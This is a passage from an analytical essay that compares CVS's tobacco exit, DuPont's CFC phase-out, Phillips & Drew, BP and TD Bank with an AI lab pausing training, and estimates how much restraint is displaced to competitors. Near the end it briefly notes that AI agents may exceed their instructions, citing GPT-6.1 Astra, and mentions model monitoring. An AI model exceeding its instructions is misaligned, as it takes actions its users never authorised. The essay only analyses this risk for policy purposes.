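CVS had strong commercial reasons to accept this loss. Merlo called the decision "an investment in our future growth". Besides its shops, CVS ran nearly 1,000 walk-in clinics and managed prescription drug plans with 65 million members for insurers and employers. The drug plans brought in $88 billion in 2014, more than the shops did. Insurers and employers pay when smokers fall ill, and CVS wanted them to see it as a partner in keeping people healthy. In *CVS Caremark Quits for Good* (2014), the company asked how its staff could advise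 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure and then sell them cigarettes.

### Sales and the share price

Sales of everything except prescriptions immediately fell, by 7.2% at established stores in the last quarter of 2014. According to Chain Store Age, growth would have been eight percentage points higher, and so slightly positive, without the loss of tobacco and the purchases that went with it.

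CVS's total revenue rose 10% in 2014, to $139 billion, and shareholders earned a return of 36.6%, compared with 25.3% for an index of large American health-care companies. Revenue grew another 10% in 2015, but the share price rose only 1.5% that year, according to CVS Health's *2015 Annual Report to Stockholders*.

Tobacco was too small a part of CVS to explain much of this in either direction. The drug-plan business grew 16% in 2014 and won $7.0 billion of new contracts for the following year, or $3.6 billion after subtracting the business it lost. CVS had hoped dropping tobacco would bring this kind of growth, but in its annual report it credited other services, such as programmes that help patients keep taking their medicine, and described the benefit of dropping tobacco as still to come.

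Goli and Chintagunta (2021) studied the effect on customers in *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?* They don't name the chain, but its size and dates match CVS's. Smokers who had bought tobacco there visited less often and spent less on other goods. Non-smokers visited slightly more often. According to the paper's online appendix, this increase came from people who had rarely shopped there before. Their spending did not make up for what the smokers took elsewhere. Total store sales fell by as much as 4%, according to *Unhealthy Sales*, from the Foster School of Business.

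### How many fewer cigarettes people bought

The best-known study of the effect on smoking is *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017). CVS paid for the study, helped design it and approved the article, and all six authors worked for the company at the time. One of them, chief medical officer Troyen Brennan, had publicly defended the decision to stop selling tobacco.

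The researchers first compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the market with the only three in their data where it had no shops: Colorado, Oregon and Washington. They used monthly sales from pharmacies, supermarkets, petrol stations and other shops, covering the 32 months before CVS stopped selling cigarettes and the eight months after. They adjusted for the season, cigarette taxes and state spending on tobacco control.

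The monthly shortfall in cigarette purchases in the CVS states grew by 0.14 packs per smoker each month. Over eight months, the shortfall totaled about five packs per smoker, or 95 million packs in all. Polinski and colleagues estimated the reduction at 1% of cigarette sales in those states.

That total leaves out an immediate rise of about half a pack per smoker per month, which the model estimated for September 2014. The researchers excluded the rise because it was not statistically significant, but it was still their best estimate of the immediate change. Counting it for all eight months cancels about four of the five packs.

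We can use these figures to roughly estimate how many cigarette sales moved from CVS to its rivals. If all $1.5 billion of annual tobacco revenue came from cigarettes, and we assume a price of $6 a pack, CVS would have sold about 167 million packs in eight months.

| Estimate of the fall in sales | Packs | Implied displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 95 million | 43% |
| Low end of the published range | 39 million | 77% |
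| High end of the published range | 152 million | 9% |
| Published estimate, counting the initial rise | about 21 million | 88% |

The published estimate is hard to believe. The 167 million packs cover the whole country, while the fall covers only 13 states, which contained only some of CVS's shops. For the estimate to be right, displacement in those states would have to be well below 43%, so most of CVS's cigarette customers there would not have replaced the cigarettes they used to buy from it. The last row is more plausible, though it depends on its assumptions.

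### Households that had bought only at CVS

Polinski and colleagues also followed 8,952 households that scanned and reported their shopping. Of these, 185 had bought cigarettes only at CVS in the three months before the change. Over the next year, 31% of them stopped buying cigarettes for at least six months, compared with 19% of households that had bought only elsewhere. After adjustment for income, education, previous purchases and other differences, the CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 81%. Households that had used both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than those that had bought only elsewhere.

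CVS-only households may have been more likely to stop because they were light smokers, who give up more easily anyway. Half of them had bought no more than four packs in three months. A comparison with the same months a year earlier, when CVS still sold cigarettes, helps to address this and also allows for seasonal changes in smoking. In that earlier year 17% of CVS-only households stopped within the follow-up period, compared with 27% after the change. Among all other households the figure was 12% in both years.

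This is the best evidence in the study that CVS's decision caused some people to stop buying cigarettes. But the 27% is 25 households out of 94. About 16 would have stopped at the previous year's rate, so the finding depends on about nine extra households. The researchers could not tell whether anyone in those households had given up smoking.

### Studies that CVS did not run

Goli and Chintagunta found no significant change in how many cigarettes the chain's loyal smokers bought. These smokers made somewhat fewer trips for tobacco but bought more each time. But the estimates are imprecise, and a rise or fall of about 15% would fit the data.

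*Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) used a government survey of nearly 14,000 smokers in metropolitan areas. It found no detectable change among people who smoked every day. Where CVS had a large share of the pharmacies, people who smoked only on some days cut down by about 0.4 cigarettes per smoking day, from an average of four. The researchers ran the same test on Rite Aid, a chain that had kept selling tobacco, and found no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. But they had only one round of the survey from before CVS stopped selling tobacco, so they could not check whether smoking was already falling faster in cities with many CVS shops.

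A third study, *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), found that attempts to quit rose by 2.2% in counties with many CVS stores, compared with counties that had none. It found no effect in rural areas and no shift from daily to occasional smoking.

These results fit together fairly well. Most regular smokers seem to have bought their cigarettes elsewhere, while some occasional smokers bought fewer or none. A fall of about 1% in total sales is a plausible upper limit, since all pharmacies together sold only about 4.5% of America's cigarettes in 2009.

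### Why some buyers did not go next door

CVS wrote in 2014 that smokers "will most likely simply go somewhere else", but in 2017 its chief medical officer told AJMC that many customers had stopped buying cigarettes instead.

Part of the explanation is that people often buy cigarettes without planning to. In surveys that Phillips and colleagues cite, between 11% and 30% of cigarette purchases were unplanned, and a quarter of smokers said they sometimes bought a pack because they saw it on display. Someone who goes to a pharmacy for toothpaste and sees no cigarettes behind the till may not think of buying any. This matters most for occasional smokers, who have few cravings until something reminds them, whereas daily smokers have cravings all day and will make a special trip.

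In surveys cited by CVS, seven out of ten smokers also said they wanted to quit, and for them a small inconvenience can be welcome. Purchases of nicotine patches rose 4% just after the change, according to CVS figures reported by Fortune (2015). CVS was running a large campaign to help people quit at the same time, so none of the studies can separate the effect of ending cigarette sales from that of the campaign.

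### Rival chains keep selling

Shortly after the announcement, eight US senators wrote to Rite Aid and Walgreens urging them to do the same. A year after CVS stopped, campaigners were still asking those two chains and Walmart to follow, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *One Year after Ending Tobacco Sales*. AJMC reported that none of the three had done so by 2017.

CVS's decision gave competing drugstores a reason to keep selling cigarettes. Those close to a CVS sold more cigarettes after it stopped, though the effect faded with distance and disappeared beyond about 2.5 kilometres. They also sold more of everything else, because smokers who came for cigarettes picked up other items, such as milk or batteries. This was the opposite of Amodei's race to the top, because the other pharmacies gained customers by not copying CVS.

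Walgreens and Rite Aid might have stopped selling cigarettes too if CVS had won large contracts because of its decision. CVS's drug-plan business grew, which was at least consistent with that, but the two chains had no clear proof that dropping tobacco had caused the growth.

### From cigarettes to AI models

A paused AI lab would probably lose more of its customers' business to rivals than CVS did. Many smokers want to quit, but few companies that use Claude to write software want to stop using it. Smokers also have to travel farther for each purchase, while a software developer only has to switch to another lab's model once. Developers on the marketplace OpenRouter take up new models within weeks.

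Limited computing power could slow that movement for a while. Other shops could order more cigarettes from the same manufacturers, but AI companies have struggled to get enough chips for their existing customers. If a large lab's customers all left in the same month, its rivals might have to turn some away, raise prices or use chips they had reserved for training.

CVS also took much less risk than a lab would. It kept more than 98% of its revenue, and dropping cigarettes didn't make its other products any worse. A year later, it could have gone back to selling the same cigarettes as Walgreens. A lab that resumed training after a year would have an outdated model and perhaps fewer of the people who knew how to build a better one.

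CVS also gave up sales of a harmful product, so public health gained directly whenever a customer didn't buy the pack elsewhere. A lab that pauses gives up training but keeps selling the models it has. If its customers leave, their money goes to competitors that are still training, whereas smokers who moved from CVS to Walgreens weren't funding the development of more dangerous cigarettes.

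## DuPont gives up CFCs, 1974 to 1988

In March 1988, the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its competitors were less free to continue than Walgreens and Rite Aid were when CVS stopped selling cigarettes, because six months before DuPont's promise, the governments of the main producing countries had signed a treaty to halve CFC production.

CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, expanded plastic foam, cleaned circuit boards and propelled the contents of spray cans. DuPont was the largest producer, with 50% of the American market and 27% of the world market in 1985, according to Smith (1998). CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of DuPont's sales. DuPont therefore had a far larger share of its market than CVS had of the tobacco market, but about as small a share of its revenue was at stake.

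### A promise to stop

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

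DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while scientists tested the theory. It also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It did not define reputable evidence or say who would judge it. Smith thinks the promise gave DuPont credibility and delayed a ban.

The consumer goods company Johnson Wax stopped using CFC propellants in its spray cans in 1975, other companies followed, and the US government banned most CFC propellants in 1978. DuPont lost a third of its CFC sales. European governments refused to go as far, so European producers kept selling CFCs to makers of spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban.

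The American share would have fallen even if nobody else had made an extra kilogram, so its fall doesn't mean Europeans took over the lost sales. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until after 1983. Few of the lost sales moved to other producers at first, because American spray cans could use other propellants. Growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam later made up for the decline.

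### The search for substitutes

DuPont began looking for CFC replacements in the mid-1970s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending at about $70 million in the second half of the decade, while Smith's figure of $3 million to $4 million a year adds up to at most $20 million over the same period. The two figures may cover different things. The most important result was HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine. DuPont patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth.

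Then DuPont stopped paying for research into CFC substitutes. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences had lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

A company that has promised to abandon a product if it proves dangerous has a good reason to keep a replacement ready. In both 1986 and 1988, DuPont said replacements were about five years away. Much of that time was for toxicity tests, which DuPont could have run in the early 1980s without knowing whether CFCs harmed ozone. The tests mattered because one promising solvent for cleaning electronics turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge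 to Chemical Industry*.

### From a limit to an exit

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had expected a slow, slight thinning, and no one was sure what had caused the hole. In June 1986, DuPont's Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland ran the standard atmospheric models with rising CFC production, and ozone fell significantly in almost every case.

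That September DuPont backed a worldwide limit on emissions. It argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and that substitutes needed incentives that neither customers nor regulators had provided. It still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels and thought that resolving the main scientific questions could take decades.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, countries agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). DuPont supported the treaty, which was milder than the rules it feared the US government would otherwise impose.

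On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to keep its promise from the 1970s. Heckert replied on 4 March that the promise stood, but that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over parts of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again to announce that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely.

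He gave no date. DuPont first aimed for 2000. In January 1990 it told Congress that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", in testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project. In October 1991 it chose 1996 as its own deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It later brought the date forward to the end of 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs. DuPont had cut its production for sale by 75% by then, but it was still making CFCs seven years after its promise to stop.

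### What competitors did

By August 1988, two of the other four American producers, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, had also said they would leave the business, but had set no dates, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Mike Harris, a spokesman for the British producer ICI, played down DuPont's announcement, saying it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear. But a week after the announcement, a British minister told Parliament that ICI was planning a rapid increase in spending on alternatives (Hansard, 1988).

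Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, went further than DuPont. In December 1988 it accepted an eventual phase-out, and in April 1989 it set a deadline of 1995. It stopped making CFCs in 1994, before any other chemical company. CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover, and it was tired of bad publicity. Solvay, the other German producer, adopted the same deadline. In June 1990 governments meeting in London strengthened the treaty from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000.

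Falkner credits DuPont with making a total ban politically possible, because governments relied on chemical companies to tell them what was technically feasible. That is plausible, but everyone had also read the panel's report, and Hoechst was under pressure from Greenpeace and the German parliament. We can't tell how much later the London agreement would have come if DuPont had kept quiet.

Joseph McGuire, who represented makers of air conditioners and refrigerators, suspected in 1988 that other companies would keep making CFCs and replace DuPont's output. At first there was little to replace, because DuPont was still producing. As it cut back, the treaty limited how much its competitors in other industrial countries could increase production. Producers in developing countries had more room to expand, and demand there was rising fast. The London agreement therefore included a fund to help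 those countries switch.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont attributes its decision to the science. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told Congress that the company had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" on the panel's findings. Another DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, similarly argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded DuPont and the US government, whose decisions then changed the choices facing everyone else.

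The dates support this explanation, because the panel's report came out between Heckert's two letters, while substitutes did not become cheaper in that time. Falkner objects that the report did not require any particular policy, and that most industries using CFCs kept defending the 50% cut after it came out. He thinks DuPont could see that regulation would become stricter and wanted to help design an orderly phase-out.

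Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit and on the threat of American regulation. The two most common CFCs made little profit by the 1980s, because the industry had too many factories and DuPont had to offer large customers discounts. Forecasters expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But nobody would pay those prices while CFCs were available, so governments had to create the market by restricting CFCs. DuPont wanted worldwide restrictions because the American ban on CFC propellants in spray cans had left European producers free to keep selling them.

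In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, the legal danger was regulation rather than lawsuits. By 1986 Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group both believed strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. An international treaty would at least bind their foreign competitors too.

DuPont could also expect to earn more from CFCs while it phased them out. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that shortages caused by the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profits. A Wall Street analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that DuPont's CFC profits had already risen by 50% in 1987. A DuPont manager later said that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", as quoted in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

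The substitutes were a worse investment than DuPont had hoped. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives. Electronics companies had by then learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, and Congress had taxed the extra profits on CFCs and restricted some of the replacements. These setbacks came after DuPont decided to give up CFCs, so they do not show that it was indifferent to profit at the time. Expiring patents, another suggested motive, are unlikely to explain the decision, since Smith dates the end of the CFC patents to the 1940s.

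New evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the decision much easier. Maxwell and Briscoe note that managers had already concluded in 1986 that the company's future lay with the substitutes. This is why the managers could agree within days to give up a product they had defended for 14 years.

### Unilateral, but after a treaty

McFarland is right that no law required DuPont to go beyond a 50% cut. But DuPont's competitors were not free to expand when it gave up CFCs, whereas the competitors of a lab that paused alone would be. DuPont had refused to stop production in the 1970s, when there was no treaty, and it asked for an international agreement in 1986, before it offered to end production. The case is good evidence that a market leader can strengthen an existing agreement, but it is much less informative about whether a leader can start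 one by going first.

### Who decides when the evidence is good enough?

DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs depended on evidence that DuPont itself would judge. The table, based mainly on Maxwell and Briscoe, compares what scientists reported with what the company did.

| Date | Scientific finding | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Promises to stop if evidence shows harm; opposes regulation |
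| By 1980 | Predicted ozone loss of 16% | Helps to found a lobbying group against further rules |
| 1982 and 1983 | Predicted loss cut to 2–4% | Has ended research on substitutes |
| 1985 | Hole over Antarctica | Supports a worldwide limit the next year |
| March 1988 | Measured losses in the northern hemisphere | Announces a complete phase-out |

Smith argues that DuPont should have published objective standards of proof in advance and stopped making CFCs once the evidence met them. This would have made the promise harder to evade, but someone would still have had to choose the right standard in 1975. A standard based on predictions would probably have required DuPont to stop around 1980, then allowed it to start again three years later. One based on measured global ozone loss would probably not have counted the Antarctic hole and would have required nothing until 1988. Anthropic set tests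 in advance for its promise to pause and still got ambiguous results.

DuPont argued that it could wait for more evidence because any damage would be gradual. The Antarctic ozone hole showed how risky that assumption was. CFCs also stay in the air for a very long time, so each year of waiting added to the later damage.

The promise still had some value, because 13 years later the senators could hold DuPont to it. The company denied that the senators' letter had influenced it. But when its representatives visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had started the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

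### Is there a substitute for frontier AI?

DuPont could replace CFCs because the chlorine that destroyed ozone was not essential for cooling. Some dangers of AI can be separated from its uses in a similar way. Anthropic, for example, sold Fable to the public and kept the less restricted Mythos for selected organisations.

The danger that an AI agent will exceed its instructions is much harder to remove because, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, it comes partly from the persistence that customers pay for. A lab that paused because it feared greater capability in general would have no substitute to sell comparable to DuPont's HFC-134a. It would also risk most of its future revenue, whereas DuPont risked 2% of its sales.

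Regulation could still make safer AI more profitable, as it did for DuPont's safer refrigerants. If governments required every lab to monitor its models as OpenAI does, rivals could no longer save computing by skipping monitoring, and labs already good at it would gain. But customers might resist the higher prices more than refrigerator makers did, because CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's cost, while computing is a lab's largest expense.

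Regulators would also have to check that the substitute was safe. HFC-134a does not deplete the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and DuPont later supported phasing out all HFCs. Some other replacements still contained chlorine. Scientists warned in 1988 that one of these might prove unacceptable, but chemical companies hurried to expand its production.

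## Phillips & Drew and BP: restraint judged by clients and investors

DuPont's shareholders had little reason to object when it gave up CFCs, which brought in only 2% of its sales. By contrast, Phillips & Drew, a British pension manager, and BP, an oil company, held back in their main businesses while competitors prospered. Phillips & Drew's clients took their money elsewhere, and BP's investors pressed it to change course.

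### Tony Dye bets on a crash

Phillips & Drew Fund Management, for a time called PDFM, was owned by the Swiss bank UBS and was one of four firms that dominated the management of British pension money. Its managers were value investors, who look for unfashionable shares that seem cheap for what the company is worth. Tony Dye, the chief investment officer from 1985, sold the firm's Japanese shares before that market collapsed. At the firm's peak in the mid-1990s he oversaw more than £60 billion, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008).

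In 1995, when London's main index, the FTSE 100, was approaching 4,000, Dye began to argue that British and American shares cost too much. Vallely reported in *Man who bets pounds 10bn on a crash* that Dye came to hold as much as 15% of his clients' money, or £10 billion, in cash and bonds, while most of the industry kept about 6% in cash. He thought shares were overpriced by up to a third. Instead, they rose by a third in about 18 months, and the Mail & Guardian estimated that this had cost his clients $4.5 billion.

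PDFM was trailing its competitors by more than 6% at the time. Holding an extra nine percentage points in cash while shares rise by a third lowers a fund's return by about three points. If the figures cover the same period, around half of the gap came from holding cash and the rest from Dye's choice of cheap shares over fashionable ones.

Some clients demanded monthly meetings, and Vallely heard that they had given Dye another six months. In 1996 PDFM won only £62 million of net new business and fell from first to 15th in an industry table, according to The Independent's *Pressure on Dye as PDFM slumps down league table* (1997). But Dye's earlier record was so good that he kept his job for another three years.

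The crash seemed to have arrived twice, in 1997 during the Asian financial crisis and in 1998 when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. Both times central banks cut interest rates and share prices recovered. Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, explains that by then the firm had warned so loudly against technology shares that it could not start buying them without losing all credibility.

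Phillips & Drew's clients had not lost money. At the end of 1999 its five-year return on shares was 11.5%, presumably per year, but this was the worst among 58 comparable funds, according to Blake (2001), in *UBS Asset Management is trying to overcome a legacy of poor performance*. More than 50 British pension clients, with $12 billion between them, left in 1999 and 2000. One was the Strathclyde Pension Fund, which withdrew £750 million, according to Euromoney's *Can UBS revive its funds business?*. The firm's funds had shrunk from £60 billion to less than £35 billion by March 2000, according to an obituary quoted in Memex's *Tony Dye RIP*. That fall is much larger than $12 billion, so if both figures are right, a lot of money must have left earlier or belonged to other kinds of client.

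The staff stayed loyal longer than the clients. At a dinner in January 2000, dozens of fund managers stood and sang "You'll Never Walk Alone" to Dye, Khan Phillips writes. On 2 March UBS announced that he was leaving and that it would merge his firm with Brinson Partners, its American fund manager (CNNMoney's *UBS revamps asset arm* (2000)). Officially Dye, who was 52, had retired, but he later told Coggan that his departure was "partly voluntary, and partly I was pushed out".

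The Nasdaq, the American index with the most technology shares, peaked eight days after the announcement.

### Why the clients could not wait

Pension trustees cannot observe whether shares are overpriced, but they can easily compare their manager's performance with that of others. *Institutional Investment in the United Kingdom*, a review for the British government in 2001, found that many trustees had little else to judge by. In its survey, 62% had no professional qualification in finance or investment, and 49% spent three hours or less preparing for investment matters. Many schemes judged managers against the average of their competitors, which encouraged managers to copy each other. The schemes were also extremely vague about how many years they would wait before judging a manager.

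An example shows how this penalises a cautious manager. Suppose shares rise by 20% a year for four years and then halve, while a cautious fund earns 5% every year. The table shows how the value of £100 invested in each changes over time.

| End of year | In shares | In the cautious fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | £105 |
| 2 | £144 | £110 |
| 3 | £173 | £116 |
| 4 | £207 | £122 |
| 5 | £104 | £128 |

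The cautious manager finishes ahead after five years, but falls further behind in each of the first four. Trustees who lose patience after three years and move their £116 into shares end up with about £69, which is less than if they had stayed with the manager or held shares throughout. Something similar happened to some real pension schemes. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, described trustees who sacked their value managers just as value investing recovered, and who in 1999 often moved the money to funds that track an index.

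Those index funds had to buy the technology shares Dye had avoided, so the clients who left him undid part of his restraint. Managers who had bought technology shares were much less likely to lose their jobs, because in a crash they would all do badly together.

In 1998 the clients had no way to tell a manager who was early from one who was wrong, so it would be unfair to call them foolish. Waiting for one of Dye's predictions to come true could take years. In 2002 he forecast that British house prices would soon fall by at least 30%, and they had not done so when he died in March 2008.

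### Vindication after the dismissal

Technology shares fell by a fifth in the second quarter of 2000. Phillips & Drew rose from 63rd of 67 pension managers to first, with a return of 6.4% (Cope, 2000, *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table*). It had not changed its approach since Dye left, and it still ranked 63rd over 12 months.

UBS reported that the firm was Britain's best pension manager for 2000 as a whole, and that its balanced fund's five-year record had risen from the bottom quarter of the rankings to the second-highest quarter. A client who left at the end of 1999 because of poor five-year results would have seen above-average five-year results a year later.

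World share prices lost more than half their value in the three years after Dye's departure. The FTSE 100 stood at about 6,400 when he left, according to the obituary quoted in Memex, so a similar fall would have taken it below the level at which he first called shares expensive. A client would have had to wait about eight years to see that.

Dye was right about the danger but lost his job anyway. Within three years UBS had dropped the Phillips & Drew name and its style of investing, and many of the people who had sung to Dye had left. In 2001 he started a small hedge fund, Contra, which returned 32.8% by the end of 2004. In early 2005 he managed a little over €400 million, a tiny fraction of what he had once run.

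Removing the cautious leaders did not stop the withdrawals. Clients withdrew a net 66.6 billion Swiss francs from UBS's institutional business in 2000, after 50.1 billion in 1999. Most of the withdrawals in 2000 came from American clients, and the pace slowed during the year. Gary Brinson, the value investor who had founded the American firm, also announced his retirement in March 2000, and many clients who had put up with years of poor results took this as a reason to leave. By December they had withdrawn $12.8 billion, almost half of the portfolios concerned. The parent bank eventually recovered, and its fund business had record net inflows of more than $10 billion in 2003, according to Institutional Investor's *Revaluing UBS*.

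### BP promises to pump less

In August 2020 BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised to turn the company into an "integrated energy company" (BP, *From International Oil Company to Integrated Energy Company*, 2020). By 2030 BP would spend ten times as much on low-carbon energy and cut its oil and gas output by 40%, from the equivalent of 2.6 million barrels of oil a day in 2019 to around 1.5 million (S&P Global, 2020).

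In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy markets, Looney reduced the cut to 25%. He said governments were asking companies like BP to invest in "today's energy system". He lost his job that September in a scandal over past relationships with colleagues, and his finance chief, Murray Auchincloss, took over.

BP's profit fell by 35% in 2024, to $8.9 billion, according to Hart Energy. A few days before BP announced this in February 2025, the press reported that Elliott Management, an American hedge fund, had bought a stake of nearly 5%. Elliott is an activist investor, meaning it buys shares in struggling companies and presses their managers to change. It told other shareholders that BP's targets for producing more green energy and less oil had destroyed value by tying the company to fixed quantities, according to The Irish Times' *BP to abandon pledge to cut oil and gas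 output* (2025).

On 26 February 2025, less than three weeks after those first reports, Auchincloss abandoned the target. BP now planned to produce between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. Euronews (2025) reported that it raised annual spending on oil and gas to $10 billion and cut planned spending on renewables by about 70%.

Elliott probably hastened the change more than it caused it. BP had scheduled the investor meeting before it knew about the stake, and some directors already thought Auchincloss was moving too slowly. Exxon, Chevron and Shell were all planning to raise production. BP's shares had done worse than Shell's and Exxon's, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025).

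### How much of BP's trouble came from restraint?

BP's shareholders were unhappy with how the shares had performed, but the promise to pump less can explain only part of the poor performance, because BP never made most of the promised cut. In 2024 it produced 2.36 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025). That was 9% below 2019, less than a quarter of the cut it had promised. Producing 9% less cannot account for a 35% fall in profit in a single year.

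The target may have hurt the shares in another way, since investors pay for future production and BP had told them to expect much less of it. The money BP put into renewables was probably a bigger problem. In October 2026 it warned that it would cut the stated value of its clean-energy businesses by another $3 billion to $4.5 billion, according to LBC's *BP to outline strategy update in December* (2026). A company can produce less oil without investing in wind farms and biogas, so these losses are weak evidence of what restraint alone costs. BP also had heavy debts. Unlike its rivals, it had been through a management scandal and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which had cost it $62.5 billion.

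Abandoning the target did not end investors' complaints. BP's shares fell on the day of the announcement, and ten months later Auchincloss left as well. Meg O'Neill, who had run the Australian gas producer Woodside, became chief executive in April 2026. In May the board removed the chairman, Albert Manifold, over bullying allegations, which he denies, according to The Irish Times' *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline* (2026). In October, Elliott was still pressing for lower costs and less debt.

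By then BP was making a great deal of money. War with Iran had nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, and pushed oil above $100 a barrel. *BP Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site AktienCheck, reports that BP earned $8.46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.21 billion a year earlier, and that more than half came from refining and trading. The quarter's total was almost as much as BP earned in all of 2024, though production was down 7%, to about 2.2 million barrels a day.

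BP's shares have done well this year, which Energy Musings' *BP plc* (2026) attributes to conditions in the oil market. BP's return to oil does not explain the gain, since new fields take years to develop and the company's output has not grown. If the war had started in 2022, Looney might have looked like a successful chief executive despite his unusual production target. O'Neill will present her strategy on 15 December.

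### A field that changes hands keeps pumping

BP had planned to reach its 40% cut "through active portfolio management", as quoted by KeyFacts Energy. For an oil company, this largely means selling fields. A sale immediately reduces the seller's output, but the wells keep running under a new owner.

BP, for example, agreed to sell its Alaskan business in 2019, before it had a target, and completed the sale in mid-2020. The private company Hilcorp paid $5.6 billion for the business, which included BP's share of Prudhoe Bay, the most productive oilfield in American history (McWilliams (2020), in *BP Wraps Sale of Alaska Business*). BP had been getting almost 74,000 barrels a day from Alaska, according to UGcenter. That equals nearly a third of the fall in BP's output between 2019 and 2024, but the sale did not reduce the world's supply.

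In a sale like this, displacement starts at 100% and goes higher if the buyer drills wells that the seller would not have paid for, because more oil then reaches the market. Prudhoe Bay could still yield more than a billion barrels, according to Alaska Business, and Hilcorp specialises in fields that larger companies no longer want. An analyst quoted by JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, said production was growing at Milne Point, another Alaskan field, where Hilcorp had bought a half share from BP in 2014.

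BP could have let its fields run down instead. World supply would then have fallen at first, although higher prices would have encouraged other producers to pump more. But BP would have given up the sale price, so this kind of restraint costs shareholders more. The target didn't distinguish between selling fields and letting them run down. It also left out BP's large stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft, as the campaign group Oil Change International (2020) pointed out.

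An AI lab could make a similarly misleading promise by pledging to halve the computing power it uses for training, then renting the spare chips to a competitor. For the pledge to be useful, the lab would have to state what will happen to its chips, models and research teams.

### TD Bank leaves structured credit

Investors sometimes reward a company for staying out of a boom. In 2005 TD Bank, one of Canada's largest, closed much of its business in structured products, which are complicated investments that banks assemble from loans, shares or other assets. Those built on American mortgages caused enormous losses in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

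The closure cost TD 100 million Canadian dollars in losses and another 29 million in restructuring, both after tax, according to TD Bank's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2005). Together that was about 6% of the year's profit. Shareholders still earned 16.9% that year, against an average of 12.9% at other Canadian banks, so TD kept their support even before the crash.

When the crash came, Canadian banks wrote off about 18 billion Canadian dollars, but TD wrote off almost nothing. Its chief executive told the US Senate that the bank had left the business because it was "not comfortable with the associated risks" (Clark, 2009, *Testimony of W Edmund Clark*). It had stayed profitable, opened almost 50 branches in a year and kept lending.

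Ed Clark had given investors a fuller explanation in January 2008. About 85% of TD's profit came from steady businesses such as ordinary banking. He thought having a small, volatile business alongside them made investors value the whole bank less, so he had set out to remove "tail risk", the small chance of an enormous loss (TD Bank's *RBC Capital Markets Canadian Bank CEO Conference* (2008)).

The reasons TD gave in 2005 were less far-sighted. In a memo to staff, it blamed the high costs of new regulation and accounting rules and said it was too small in the business to carry them, according to GlobalCapital's *TD Says Compliance Costs Force Biz Closure*. The exit was also incomplete, as TD kept trading structured credit with its own money and serving clients in Canada, GlobalCapital's *TD set to cutback exotics* reported. Clark may well have worried about a crash too, but the decision would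 have made sense without one.

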